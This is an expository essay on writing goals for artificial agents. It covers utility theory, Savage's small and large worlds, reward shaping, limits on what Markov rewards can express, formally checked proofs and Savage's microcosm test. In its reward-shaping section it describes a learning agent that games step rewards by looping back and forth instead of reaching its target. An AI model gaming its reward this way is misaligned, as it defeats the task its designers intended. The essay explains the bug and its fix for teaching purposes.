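# Specifying an agent's goals in small and large worlds

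## Utility functions, and what makes a world small or large

Specifying a goal for an artificial agent means stating what it should bring about, precisely enough to rank its possible actions. The goal usually takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. An agent that works this way predicts the outcome of each available action, computes that outcome's utility and takes the action with the highest result. Economists, statisticians and philosophers developed the underlying theory between the 1920s and the 1950s.

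The rule is harder to write in some settings than in others. For a finished game of Go, it takes a line or two. After the dead stones are removed, each player's score is the number of points their stones occupy plus the number of empty points they surround. White also receives the agreed compensation for moving second, and the higher total wins. Any two programmers who follow this description will get the same result from the same board.

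"I have coffee" describes an outcome too, and people recognise it easily. For a machine to score it, someone has to define what counts as coffee and what counts as having it, when to check, and whether half a cup now is better than a full one in twenty minutes. Nobody has written a formal version that holds outside a controlled setting. The rules of Go fix when to score the outcome, but here the designer has to choose. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook that uses a coffee-delivering robot as its example, gives the robot's modules different horizons. The module that keeps the robot stable may run forever, whereas a planner that only has to reach some location does not plan past its arrival. If the robot's planning stops when it hands over the coffee, anything that goes wrong afterwards does not affect which plan it picks.

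*practical tools and agents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues from this kind of contrast. In working AI systems, a utility function is a mathematical function, and an optimiser is a procedure that searches for the input giving that function its highest value. People on the forum had in mind a "utility" over the real world, described in natural language. The post argues that implementing this would seem to take a major breakthrough in the philosophy of mind. To judge such a strong claim, we need to define exactly what changes between the Go board and the kitchen.

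### Agents, states and expected utility

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats an agent as a physical entity viewed in terms of its perceptions and actions. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and produces an act, which may be to do nothing. Its environment consists of a set of states, including a starting state, and two functions. One determines the next state from the current state and the agent's act, and the other determines what the agent observes in each state, which may be only a small part of what is there. They define a utility function as one that assigns a real number to a whole history of states. In Go, only the last state affects the score, but when a robot fetches coffee, earlier states may matter too because it can break things on the way.

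Decision theorists use "state" a little more narrowly, for the features of the world that the agent does not control and that affect how its act turns out. An agent that does not know the state cannot simply pick the act with the best outcome. It can instead rank acts by expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

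The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home when the probability of rain is 0.6. Without the umbrella, the walker will be either wet, with utility 0, or dry and unencumbered, with utility 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. With the umbrella, the walker will be dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with utility 5, and so should take it. If the utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the three outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

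A designer needs to do more than rank the outcomes from best to worst, because under uncertainty the sizes of the gaps between their utilities also affect the agent's choice. Only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

### Written functions and fitted ones

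An explicit utility function is one that somebody writes down in advance and the agent computes. The LessWrong post gives its typical form as f(x) = h(g(x)), where x is a candidate action, g predicts the state of the world that would follow, and h scores that state with a number. For a self-driving car, f might measure risk, discomfort and time along a path in a driving simulator, and the optimiser would look for the path that minimises f.

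Other systems contain no such function, but an observer can still describe them as if they did. The post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a critique in which Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that Google Maps does not seek to maximise any utility, though one could fit a utility function to it. Russell and Subramanian likewise place the utility function outside the agent, where it defines the designer's problem, and say that an explicit copy inside the agent is "by no means required". In their example, the designer of a mail-sorting machine wants accurate sorting, few rejected letters and no jams. A machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision procedures on each letter can do well by that measure without ever calculating it.

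John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a fitted function exists for any agent whose preferences are consistent in a particular sense. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. Take a finite set of outcomes and every lottery that one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four conditions on an agent's preferences among these:

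- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ordering, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

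An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some function u assigns a number to every outcome such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected value of u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The encyclopedia's example shows how to derive utilities from preferences. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offer the person either a certain trip to Bangkok or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

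Knowing that a sensible person's wishes about coffee have a utility function doesn't settle the coffee problem, because the theorem constructs that function from preferences. Someone must first supply the preferences over a list of outcomes, which the theorem takes as given, and in the kitchen nobody has the list. The theorem also doesn't provide a rule for computing u from a description of an outcome. The function could be a table with one entry per outcome and no pattern that would let a programmer shorten it.

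A person's preferences may not fit any utility function. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 chances of $2,400 and one chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. Removing 66 chances of $2,400 from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so the two preferences together violate independence, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both. The economist Maurice Allais introduced choices of this kind in the early 1950s.

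### Utility, reward and value

A utility function scores an outcome or a history. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and designers build or train the agent to maximize the total over time. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, as receiving an observation and a reward after each action and choosing the action with the highest expected sum of rewards. A designer can treat that sum as a utility function, but it scores what the agent receives rather than the state of the world the designer had in mind.

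Value, in the technical sense, is the best score an agent can still reach from its current state. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a game in which a player changes a number each round and only the final number earns points. Suppose it earns as many points as the number itself. In the second-to-last round, 97 has a value of 99 because the best available move adds 2. This value is derived from the utility function and the permitted moves by working backwards from the end.

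When a game has too many positions to work backwards through them all, programs learn to estimate each position's value from play. These estimates can be badly wrong even when the utility function is exactly right. A weak Go program loses because it misjudges positions in the middle of the game, so its losses don't show that the scoring rule is wrong.

### Savage's two proverbs

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as they are in casino games. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has weather statistics at best, and must judge whether they apply that day. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a set of states and a set of outcomes, and defined an act as any assignment of an outcome to every state. If an agent's preferences over all these acts satisfy his axioms,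 an observer can use those preferences to derive both the agent's probabilities for the states and its utilities for the outcomes.

This requires a lot of the agent, who must rank every possible act, where an act assigns an outcome to each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a stroll with two states, rain and no rain, and three outcomes, ranging from very comfortable to miserable and wet. The agent must rank nine acts, including one on which the stroll is miserable and wet whatever the weather. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion acts to rank.

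Savage did not suppose that anyone could run a whole life like this. He summed up his approach with the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Ken Binmore's *Making decisions in large worlds* uses both proverbs to define a world as small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if it contains bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them. In a small world, someone can list and assess the states, acts and consequences before choosing, while in a large world some states, consequences or rules are still unknown or undescribed when the designer sets the goal. Savage thought it "ridiculous" and "preposterous" to treat every world as small. He regarded a small world as a simplification of an idealised complete description, the "grand world", and thought that choosing a suitable one may be a matter of judgement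 and experience, for which he could give no general criteria.

One of his examples fits the definition poorly. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, his son, Sam Savage (2020), quotes him as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan a picnic or play a game of chess on this principle. The picnic is easy to accept as a large world, but chess has fixed rules, a fully visible board and three possible results, and if chess is large then so is Go. The elder Savage was thinking about planning, and chess is as impossible to plan completely as a picnic, because nobody can prepare a reply to every line of play. A picnic is also hard to score, but specifying the goal of chess is easier than planning a game, because the rules assign a result to every finished game, including those that nobody will ever play.

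### Five senses of size

"Large" evidently covers several difficulties. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* (Drechsler 2012) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that Savage's small worlds exclude. An agent faces ambiguity when it cannot settle on a single set of probabilities, option uncertainty when it cannot say which consequence an act would have in a given state, and state space uncertainty when its list of states is incomplete, so that something unforeseen can happen.

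A slightly different division, into five questions, is more useful for writing goals. How many states does the world have? Does the designer know its rules? Can the agent observe its state? Is the agent's ontology fixed? The ontology is the set of things and properties that the agent's world-model (its internal description of its surroundings) uses to describe the world. Is the agent itself part of that world?

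The number of states matters least to how hard a goal is to specify. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows up to 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172, yet the scoring rule is no longer than the one for a 9-by-9 practice board. The number of states does affect how hard it is to play well. Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program which reasons its way to the right move may take 10^50 times too long. Although "maximise expected points" is a complete statement of the goal, they claim that no program on a standard personal computer could do this against grandmasters under tournament rules.

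Unknown rules cause more serious problems. In f(x) = h(g(x)), h scores whatever g predicts, so if g is faulty, even a perfect h will favour the wrong actions. Ambiguity and option uncertainty both make g less reliable. The problem arises to a small degree even in tournament chess, where a program that searches every line to the end will find the best move on the board but lose on time, because its search doesn't account for the clock.

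Hidden states make a goal harder to write when the score depends on them. For example, a robot's utility function may refer to coffee, but its camera only registers brown liquid in a cup. Poker does not have this problem, because although a player cannot see the other hands, "chips at the end of the night" is as easy to compute as a Go score.

The ontology of Go consists of points, stones and turns, and nothing that happens during a game adds to it, but a robot that learns about kitchens may come to describe them in terms its designer never used. Demski and Garrabrant list the "ontological crisis" among their open problems. In such a crisis, an agent's model, or even its goal, turns out to use a different ontology from the real world's. A missing state, as in Drechsler's state space uncertainty, is easier to repair because the designer can sometimes add it using the existing vocabulary.

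Demski and Garrabrant, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use two characters to explain the agent's own place in the world. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Most formal theories of choice describe agents like Alexei. AIXI is an extreme case because it considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it could not exist inside any environment it considers.

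For Emmy, even the meaning of "choosing the best act" is unclear, because an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove things about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a $5 bill, a $10 bill and an agent that values only money. The agent searches for a proof that "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10.

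Consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If there were a proof of this sentence, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of the sentence would then be true, the second because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would imply its truth. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove "a proof of P would imply P", one can also prove P. So with enough time to search, the agent finds a proof of the sentence and takes the $5.

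This world has two acts, known rules and very few states, and its utility function is sound. The fault is in the procedure for comparing acts, so the example is more a problem for the optimiser than for whoever wrote the goal. Being part of the world also causes problems for the goal itself. Emmy's model of her surroundings has to be far coarser than the surroundings are, so her utility function must give sensible numbers to coarse descriptions. She can also rebuild herself, and might change her original goal while making an improvement. A Go program faces neither difficulty as long as it can affect only the board.

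## Writing the function when the rules of the world are known

When a designer can describe every state of a world and knows its rules, writing a goal takes little work. The designer writes down the states and the rules for moving between them, scores each possible end state, and has an optimiser search for the act with the best result. In the formula f(x) = h(g(x)), g represents the rules and h the scores.

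Take a cannon that fires at 100 metres per second over flat ground, in a vacuum, at a target 800 metres away. The only choice, x, is the elevation of the barrel. By the laws of motion the ball lands g(x) = (100²/9.8) × sin 2x metres away, or about 1,020 × sin 2x. The score h is minus the distance between that point and the target, so

f(x) = −|1,020 × sin 2x − 800|

Two elevations, about 26 and 64 degrees, reach the highest possible value, 0. The function gives the flat shot and the high lob the same value, so a designer who cares how long the ball stays in the air has to add a term for it. If the target moves out of range, to 1,200 metres, the best elevation is 45 degrees, and the ball falls 180 metres short. With air resistance, there is no simple formula for the landing point. The designer can then replace g with a simulation that moves the ball forward in small time steps, without changing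 the definition of h. The optimiser can try an elevation, check where the simulated ball lands, and adjust.

For a route planner, x is a list of roads, g adds up the minutes and the tolls, and h turns the two totals into one number. Suppose one route takes 26 minutes and is free, while another takes 20 minutes and has a €3 toll. If the driver values a minute at 40 cents, the free route comes to €10.40 and the toll route to €11. At 60 cents a minute they come to €15.60 and €15, so the toll route is better. Somebody has to choose this rate, because no map contains it. The program can then compare any two routes in the country.

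The planner doesn't need to look at every route. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads, so the rest of the journey from a junction costs the same however the driver got there. When the planner has found two ways to reach a junction, it can therefore drop the more expensive one. This shortcut fails if the second toll of the day is half price, because the cost of a road then depends on the roads taken before it.

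### A short rule for a very large game

Go has vastly more states than a road map has junctions. In *Combinatorics of Go*, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) call a position legal if every connected group of same-coloured stones touches at least one empty point. On a 2-by-2 board, 57 of the 81 possible arrangements are legal. On the full board only about 1.2 per cent are, but that is still roughly 2 × 10^170 positions. The Chess Programming Wiki's page on *John Tromp* dates a good approximation to 2006 and the exact count to January 2016.

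None of this lengthens the scoring rule. Tromp and Farnebäck leave scoring out of their work because their results don't depend on it, but they remark that it accounts for the major differences between rulesets. People have therefore written the goal of Go in more than one way, and the programmer has to pick a version. Even removing dead stones takes some judgement, since human players usually agree on which stones are dead by looking at the board. Programs can avoid this judgement by playing on until one side has captured the dead stones, and then counting what is left.

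Chess and Go programs also need to estimate who is ahead in the middle of a game to play well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a hand-written function based on the pieces on each side and features of their placement. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network trained to predict the winner from the position.

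These estimates are separate from the goal, but AlphaGo's depended on it. A computer could apply the scoring rule to every practice game, which gave the network millions of correct results to learn from. Nobody could produce training data for the coffee task this way without first writing a scoring rule, which the task lacks.

### Rewards for getting closer

A learning agent may play for a long time before it reaches a result that earns any reward. Designers therefore often add small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The agent maximises the total, so these extra rewards can change what it does.

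Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, ten steps from a target. It earns 100 for reaching the target, which ends the run, and it can take at most 1,000 steps. To help it learn, the designer adds 1 for each step towards the target but subtracts nothing for a step back. An agent that walks straight to the target earns 110. An agent that steps forward and back 495 times, then uses its last ten steps to reach the target, earns 495 + 10 + 100 = 605. If there were no step limit and later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, the agent would earn the most by never arriving.

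Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. To build a reward of the safe form, the designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a move from one state to the next, the extra reward is

F = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it is delayed. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and adding F to the original reward does not change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra reward of any other form changes the best policy in at least some environments.

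In the corridor, let γ = 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the target. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 still earns −4 − (−5) = 1, but the step back now earns −5 − (−4) = −1, so the loop earns zero. Any walk that ends at the target collects exactly 10 in extra rewards, so the agent gains nothing by wandering. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the same intuition for the undiscounted case, that the extra rewards around any closed loop should add up to zero.

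The general proof uses the same cancellation. Along a path, the potential of each state in the middle enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After n steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, the left-hand term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(first state), which is the same for every policy. In a task that ends, the designer gives every end state a potential of zero. When γ is below 1, the extra rewards around a single loop no longer cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99, an agent that goes from distance 5 to 4 and back gains about 0.1 in extra reward, but the delay reduces the extra rewards still to come by the same amount.

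This form of shaping is closely related to the estimates in game programs. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that receives none but starts with Φ built into its estimates of how good each action is. The two make the same updates throughout learning. A safe shaping reward is therefore a hint about which states are promising, like Deep Blue's piece count. The +1 in the corridor was also meant as a hint, but it became part of the goal because nothing cancelled it.

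### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

The rewards in the corridor depend only on the agent's current state, its action and the next state. Researchers call these Markov rewards, and most learning algorithms use them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer who knows the environment completely can express any task as a Markov reward. They considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward expresses.

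Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state. To see why this fails, picture two rooms, left and right, each with buttons 1 and 2. The agent moves to the other room whichever button it presses. The acceptable policies are "1 on the left, 2 on the right" and "2 on the left, 1 on the right". Let the rewards be a and b for buttons 1 and 2 on the left, and c and d for buttons 1 and 2 on the right. Each round trip then earns:

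| Button on the left | Button on the right | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | a + d |
| 2 | 1 | yes | b + c |
| 1 | 1 | no | a + c |
| 2 | 2 | no | b + d |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Because these totals are equal, the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies c and d by the same factor, so the totals stay equal. Abel and colleagues give a more natural task with the same problem, which is to "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

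A designer can solve the button problem by including the last button pressed in the state and giving a reward of 1 for pressing the other one. The same approach works for the half-price toll, since the planner can treat "at this junction, toll already paid" and "at this junction, no toll paid" as different states. The drawback is that the state space becomes larger.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this was more common when the policies in a set differed more. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, so the experiment doesn't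 show how often a designer would face this problem in practice.

Another result from Abel and colleagues matters more for larger worlds. They showed that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. Suppose the task is to press button 1, which leads to the red room in one building and the blue room in another, while button 2 does the reverse. If rewards depend only on which room the agent is in, the red room must have a higher reward than the blue room in the first building and a lower one in the second. The designer could reward the button press instead, but they proved that some tasks have no such solution. A designer who isn't sure of the rules may therefore be unable to write the reward function, even with a clear idea of the task.

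### What a goal must be like to have a reward

Abel and colleagues found individual tasks that no reward can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) looks for the exact conditions under which a goal can be written as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories.

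If those preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, they have a utility function, and a designer can always get a reward from it by paying the change in utility at each step. The catch is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may take a complete memory. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a condition they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the same first step t comes before two different histories. The strength of the preference between them may then shrink by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t, but the preference may not reverse. Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

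u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every first step t and every later history h.

The two rooms violate the added condition because the button pressed on the left determines which button the designer prefers on the right. The designer prefers button 2 on the right after button 1 on the left, and button 1 on the right after button 2 on the left.

Some attitudes to risk cause the same problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts a multiple of the variance as a penalty. If the two chance results are equally likely, always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the chance result always gives a total of 1, with no variance. This second plan is better when the multiple is greater than 2. The agent must know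 the chance result to follow it, so the designer has to include that result in the state.

A better memory does not help with every goal. For example, a delivery firm may want its van to carry as many parcels as possible while keeping average fuel use within a budget. Plan A delivers 10 parcels and uses exactly the budget. Plan B delivers 30 but uses a litre too much, so the firm must choose A over B. Plan C delivers nothing and uses a litre less than the budget. Flipping a coin to choose between A and C delivers 5 parcels on average, while flipping one to choose between B and C delivers 15. Both stay within the budget on average, so the firm now prefers the option that includes B. This reversal breaks the independence condition, as Allais's choices do, and no single utility function fits these preferences. Bowling and colleagues use a small example of this kind to show that goals with limits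 on averages can fall outside the reward hypothesis.

A designer can keep such limits by using several reward numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of Markov rewards can pick it out. For the two rooms, one number could count presses of button 1 and another presses of button 2, and the agent would be required to press each button once per round trip. Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this expressive power means breaking at least one of their conditions.

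These limits don't affect the cannon, the ordinary route planner or Go, where adding up costs or scoring the end state is enough. In other problems, even a designer who knows all the rules may be unable to write the goal as the kind of reward that standard learning algorithms use. In most of the cases above, though, the designer can still state the goal exactly in some other form.

### Proofs that a computer can check

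Formal mathematics provides exact goals for much harder work. Mathematicians can write a statement and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Here x is the text of a proof, g runs the checker on it, and h is 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The designer of the cannon needed a model of how the ball would fly, but a program searching for proofs can run the actual checker on every attempt. Unless the checker has a fault, no invalid proof scores 1, whereas a faulty program can pass software tests.

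AI companies now use such checks on research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI released proofs of ten longstanding open problems that its Astra model had generated. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for an unproved step. On 6 October, alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published a much larger collection of proofs from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of them. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

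Human readers still have to check much of the collection. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A checker would reject a formal proof that depended on such an error.

The checker cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. A conjecture by Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus illustrates the danger. It states that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

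4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

If someone states the conjecture in Lean using natural numbers, division rounds down. Then 4/n is 0 for every n above 4, and 1/2 is also 0, so x = y = z = 2 satisfies the equation. The remaining cases, 2, 3 and 4, are just as easy. The checker will accept a valid proof a few lines long, but that proof won't establish the conjecture. To state the conjecture correctly, the author has to specify that the fractions are rational numbers.

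Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that its staff helped write the Lean versions of the August proofs and take responsibility for their correctness. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, from a little-known news site, reasonably points out that outside experts still need to check the translation into code.

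Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the reader needs to examine only the statement and the definitions it uses. Anyone who knows the Erdős–Straus conjecture can catch the mistake by trying n = 5, where x = y = z = 2 would make 4/5 equal to 3/2. The proof checker cannot catch it, because it receives only the faulty statement.

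## Checking whether a small model can stand in for the wider world

A designer who writes a utility function over a short list of outcomes needs some way to tell which omissions matter. The cannon's formula leaves out the wind on a real firing range, and the route planner leaves out the roadworks that will start next week. Either omission can lead to a bad choice. The route planner also leaves out the colour of the car in front, but that omission can't lead to a bad choice.

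In a section of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) asks how a small world must be related to the grand world for choices in the small one to be right in the grand one. He talks about the grand world "tongue in cheek" because he does not expect anyone to describe it completely.

### Prizes that are really gambles

Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. Buying the convertible is a gamble on holidays, illness and inflation, although the simplest analysis treats all three options as certain enjoyments. The convertible is more fragile than the sedan, and is the better choice only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm and scenic place. He would regret buying either car if someone in his family fell ill and he needed the cash, and he would be glad to have bought either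 if prices rose steeply.

Now suppose that Jones chooses between lottery tickets whose prizes are the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars and nothing. A state of this small world specifies which prize goes with each ticket. It is a set of grand-world states, since "ticket 7 wins the convertible" covers every complete description of the world in which ticket 7 wins it, with or without the holiday. A small-world consequence, such as the convertible, is really a grand-world act, because what it is worth to Jones depends on the grand-world state. Its utility is an average over everything the small world leaves out:

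U(convertible) = Σ P(s) × (worth of the convertible in s), summed over all grand-world states s

A cash prize is more complicated because it lets Jones choose among many purchases. Savage suggests representing the prize by the best act it makes available.

### An umbrella, a sunhat and the weather

Suppose someone is about to receive either an umbrella or a sunhat, and rain has a probability of 0.5.

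| | Worth in rain | Worth in dry weather | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Sunhat | 0 | 8 | 4 |

A designer who leaves out the weather has two outcomes, worth 5 and 4. If the agent gives the umbrella when a fair coin lands heads, the small model gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5. Including the weather produces four equally likely cases, worth 10, 0, 0 and 8, which also average 4.5. Giving the umbrella on tails instead makes no difference, so the small model is right.

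The choice of item can also depend on the weather. "Umbrella in rain, hat in dry weather" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, and the reverse assignment is worth 0. The small model still values both at 4.5, because each gives the umbrella half the time. An agent that relies on this model will turn down the assignment worth 9 for an umbrella worth 5. If it can choose only between these two assignments, it will be indifferent and may take the one worth 0.

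Many cases lie between the coin and the weather. If a forecast is right with probability q in either weather, giving the umbrella when it predicts rain and the hat otherwise is worth 9q, or 7.2 when the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time.

The size of the error is a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let D be the umbrella's advantage over the hat, which is 10 in rain and −8 in dry weather. Let I be 1 if the person gets the umbrella and 0 if not. Then

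true value = small-model value + Cov(I, D), where Cov(I, D) = E(I × D) − E(I) × E(D)

D averages 1. When the umbrella comes with the rain, the covariance is 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, and in the reverse case it is −4 − 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. For the coin, it is zero. The weather causes trouble only when it is connected both with who gets what and with what the things are worth. A designer can safely leave out anything unconnected with at least one of the two, as long as the averages are right.

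### A model that passes the axioms with the wrong probabilities

Savage calls a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his axioms and gives the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. A pseudo-microcosm satisfies the axioms, but its probabilities or utilities may differ from those of the grand world.

One of the axioms requires the ranking of two consequences to stay the same whichever event occurs. A small world with the weather as its states and the umbrella and the hat as its consequences violates this axiom, because the umbrella is better in rain and the hat in dry weather. It is not even a pseudo-microcosm, and anyone who asked the person about rainy and dry days separately would discover the problem.

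A pseudo-microcosm gives no such warning. In Savage's own example, the grand world is a square with sides of length 1, and its state is a point (x, y), with every point equally likely. The small world records x and ignores y. Its consequences are nothing and various amounts of a single prize, whose worth h(x, y) is always positive but varies across the square. A larger amount is better than a smaller one wherever the point falls, so the axioms hold. But someone who works out the person's probabilities from their preferences will get a density of

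q(x) = (average of h along the line at x) ÷ (average of h over the whole square)

The true density is 1 everywhere, and q matches it only if h has the same average along every line.

Suppose the prize is ice-cream vouchers, each worth 3 on a hot day and 1 on a cool day, and that hot and cool days are equally likely. Two vouchers are better than one in any weather. The person is indifferent between getting one voucher if the day is hot and three if it is cool, since both have an expected value of 1.5. An observer who doesn't know that vouchers are worth more on hot days will conclude that the person thinks a hot day is three times as likely as a cool one, with a probability of 3/4.

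This wrong probability still gives the right choices. Suppose the agent must choose between one voucher if the day is hot, which is really worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and two vouchers if it is cool, which are really worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. A voucher is worth 2 on average, so the model with the observer's probabilities gives these options values of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.25 × 4 = 1. If a designer consults the weather records and corrects the probability to 1/2, the model gives values of 1 and 2, and the agent makes the wrong choice. Savage proved, somewhat to his surprise, that the averaged utilities work in every pseudo-microcosm, so only the probabilities can be wrong.

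### Savage's test and his doubts about it

Savage's test for a true microcosm is that, for every two consequences f and f′ and every small-world event B with a probability above zero,

E(f − f′ given B) = E(f − f′)

To pass the test, events in the small world must not change how much better one prize is than another, on average. The umbrella's advantage over the hat is 1, and it stays 1 if the coin lands heads but rises to 10 if it rains. A voucher's advantage over nothing is 2, but rises to 3 on a hot day. A small world that passes the test also satisfies all of Savage's axioms except one, which requires events of arbitrarily small probability. The designer can supply those events by adding a long series of coin tosses to the states.

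Applying the test requires averaging over the grand world, and Savage was dissatisfied because he saw no way to do this "without taking the grand world much too seriously". He noticed that two consequences, each worth the same in every grand-world state, would pass the test automatically, and that in a pseudo-microcosm one such pair is enough. But after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, he reluctantly admitted that the idea of such a consequence also takes the grand world seriously. Even the worth of a thousand dollars varies between grand-world states, because inflation reduces it.

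In some cases he was confident without doing the calculation. When someone draws numbered tickets from a drum, the numbers are connected to the rest of an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery. They are then statistically independent of what the prizes are worth, and the small model passes the test. He thought the danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a microcosm was remote, although the lack of a usable criterion was "ground for caution".

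This confidence is reasonable for a lottery run by strangers, but less so when other people choose which gambles to offer. Someone who knows how the weather affects the prizes can offer the agent a hat in rain and an umbrella in dry weather, and the agent will pay up to 4.5 for an assignment worth 0.

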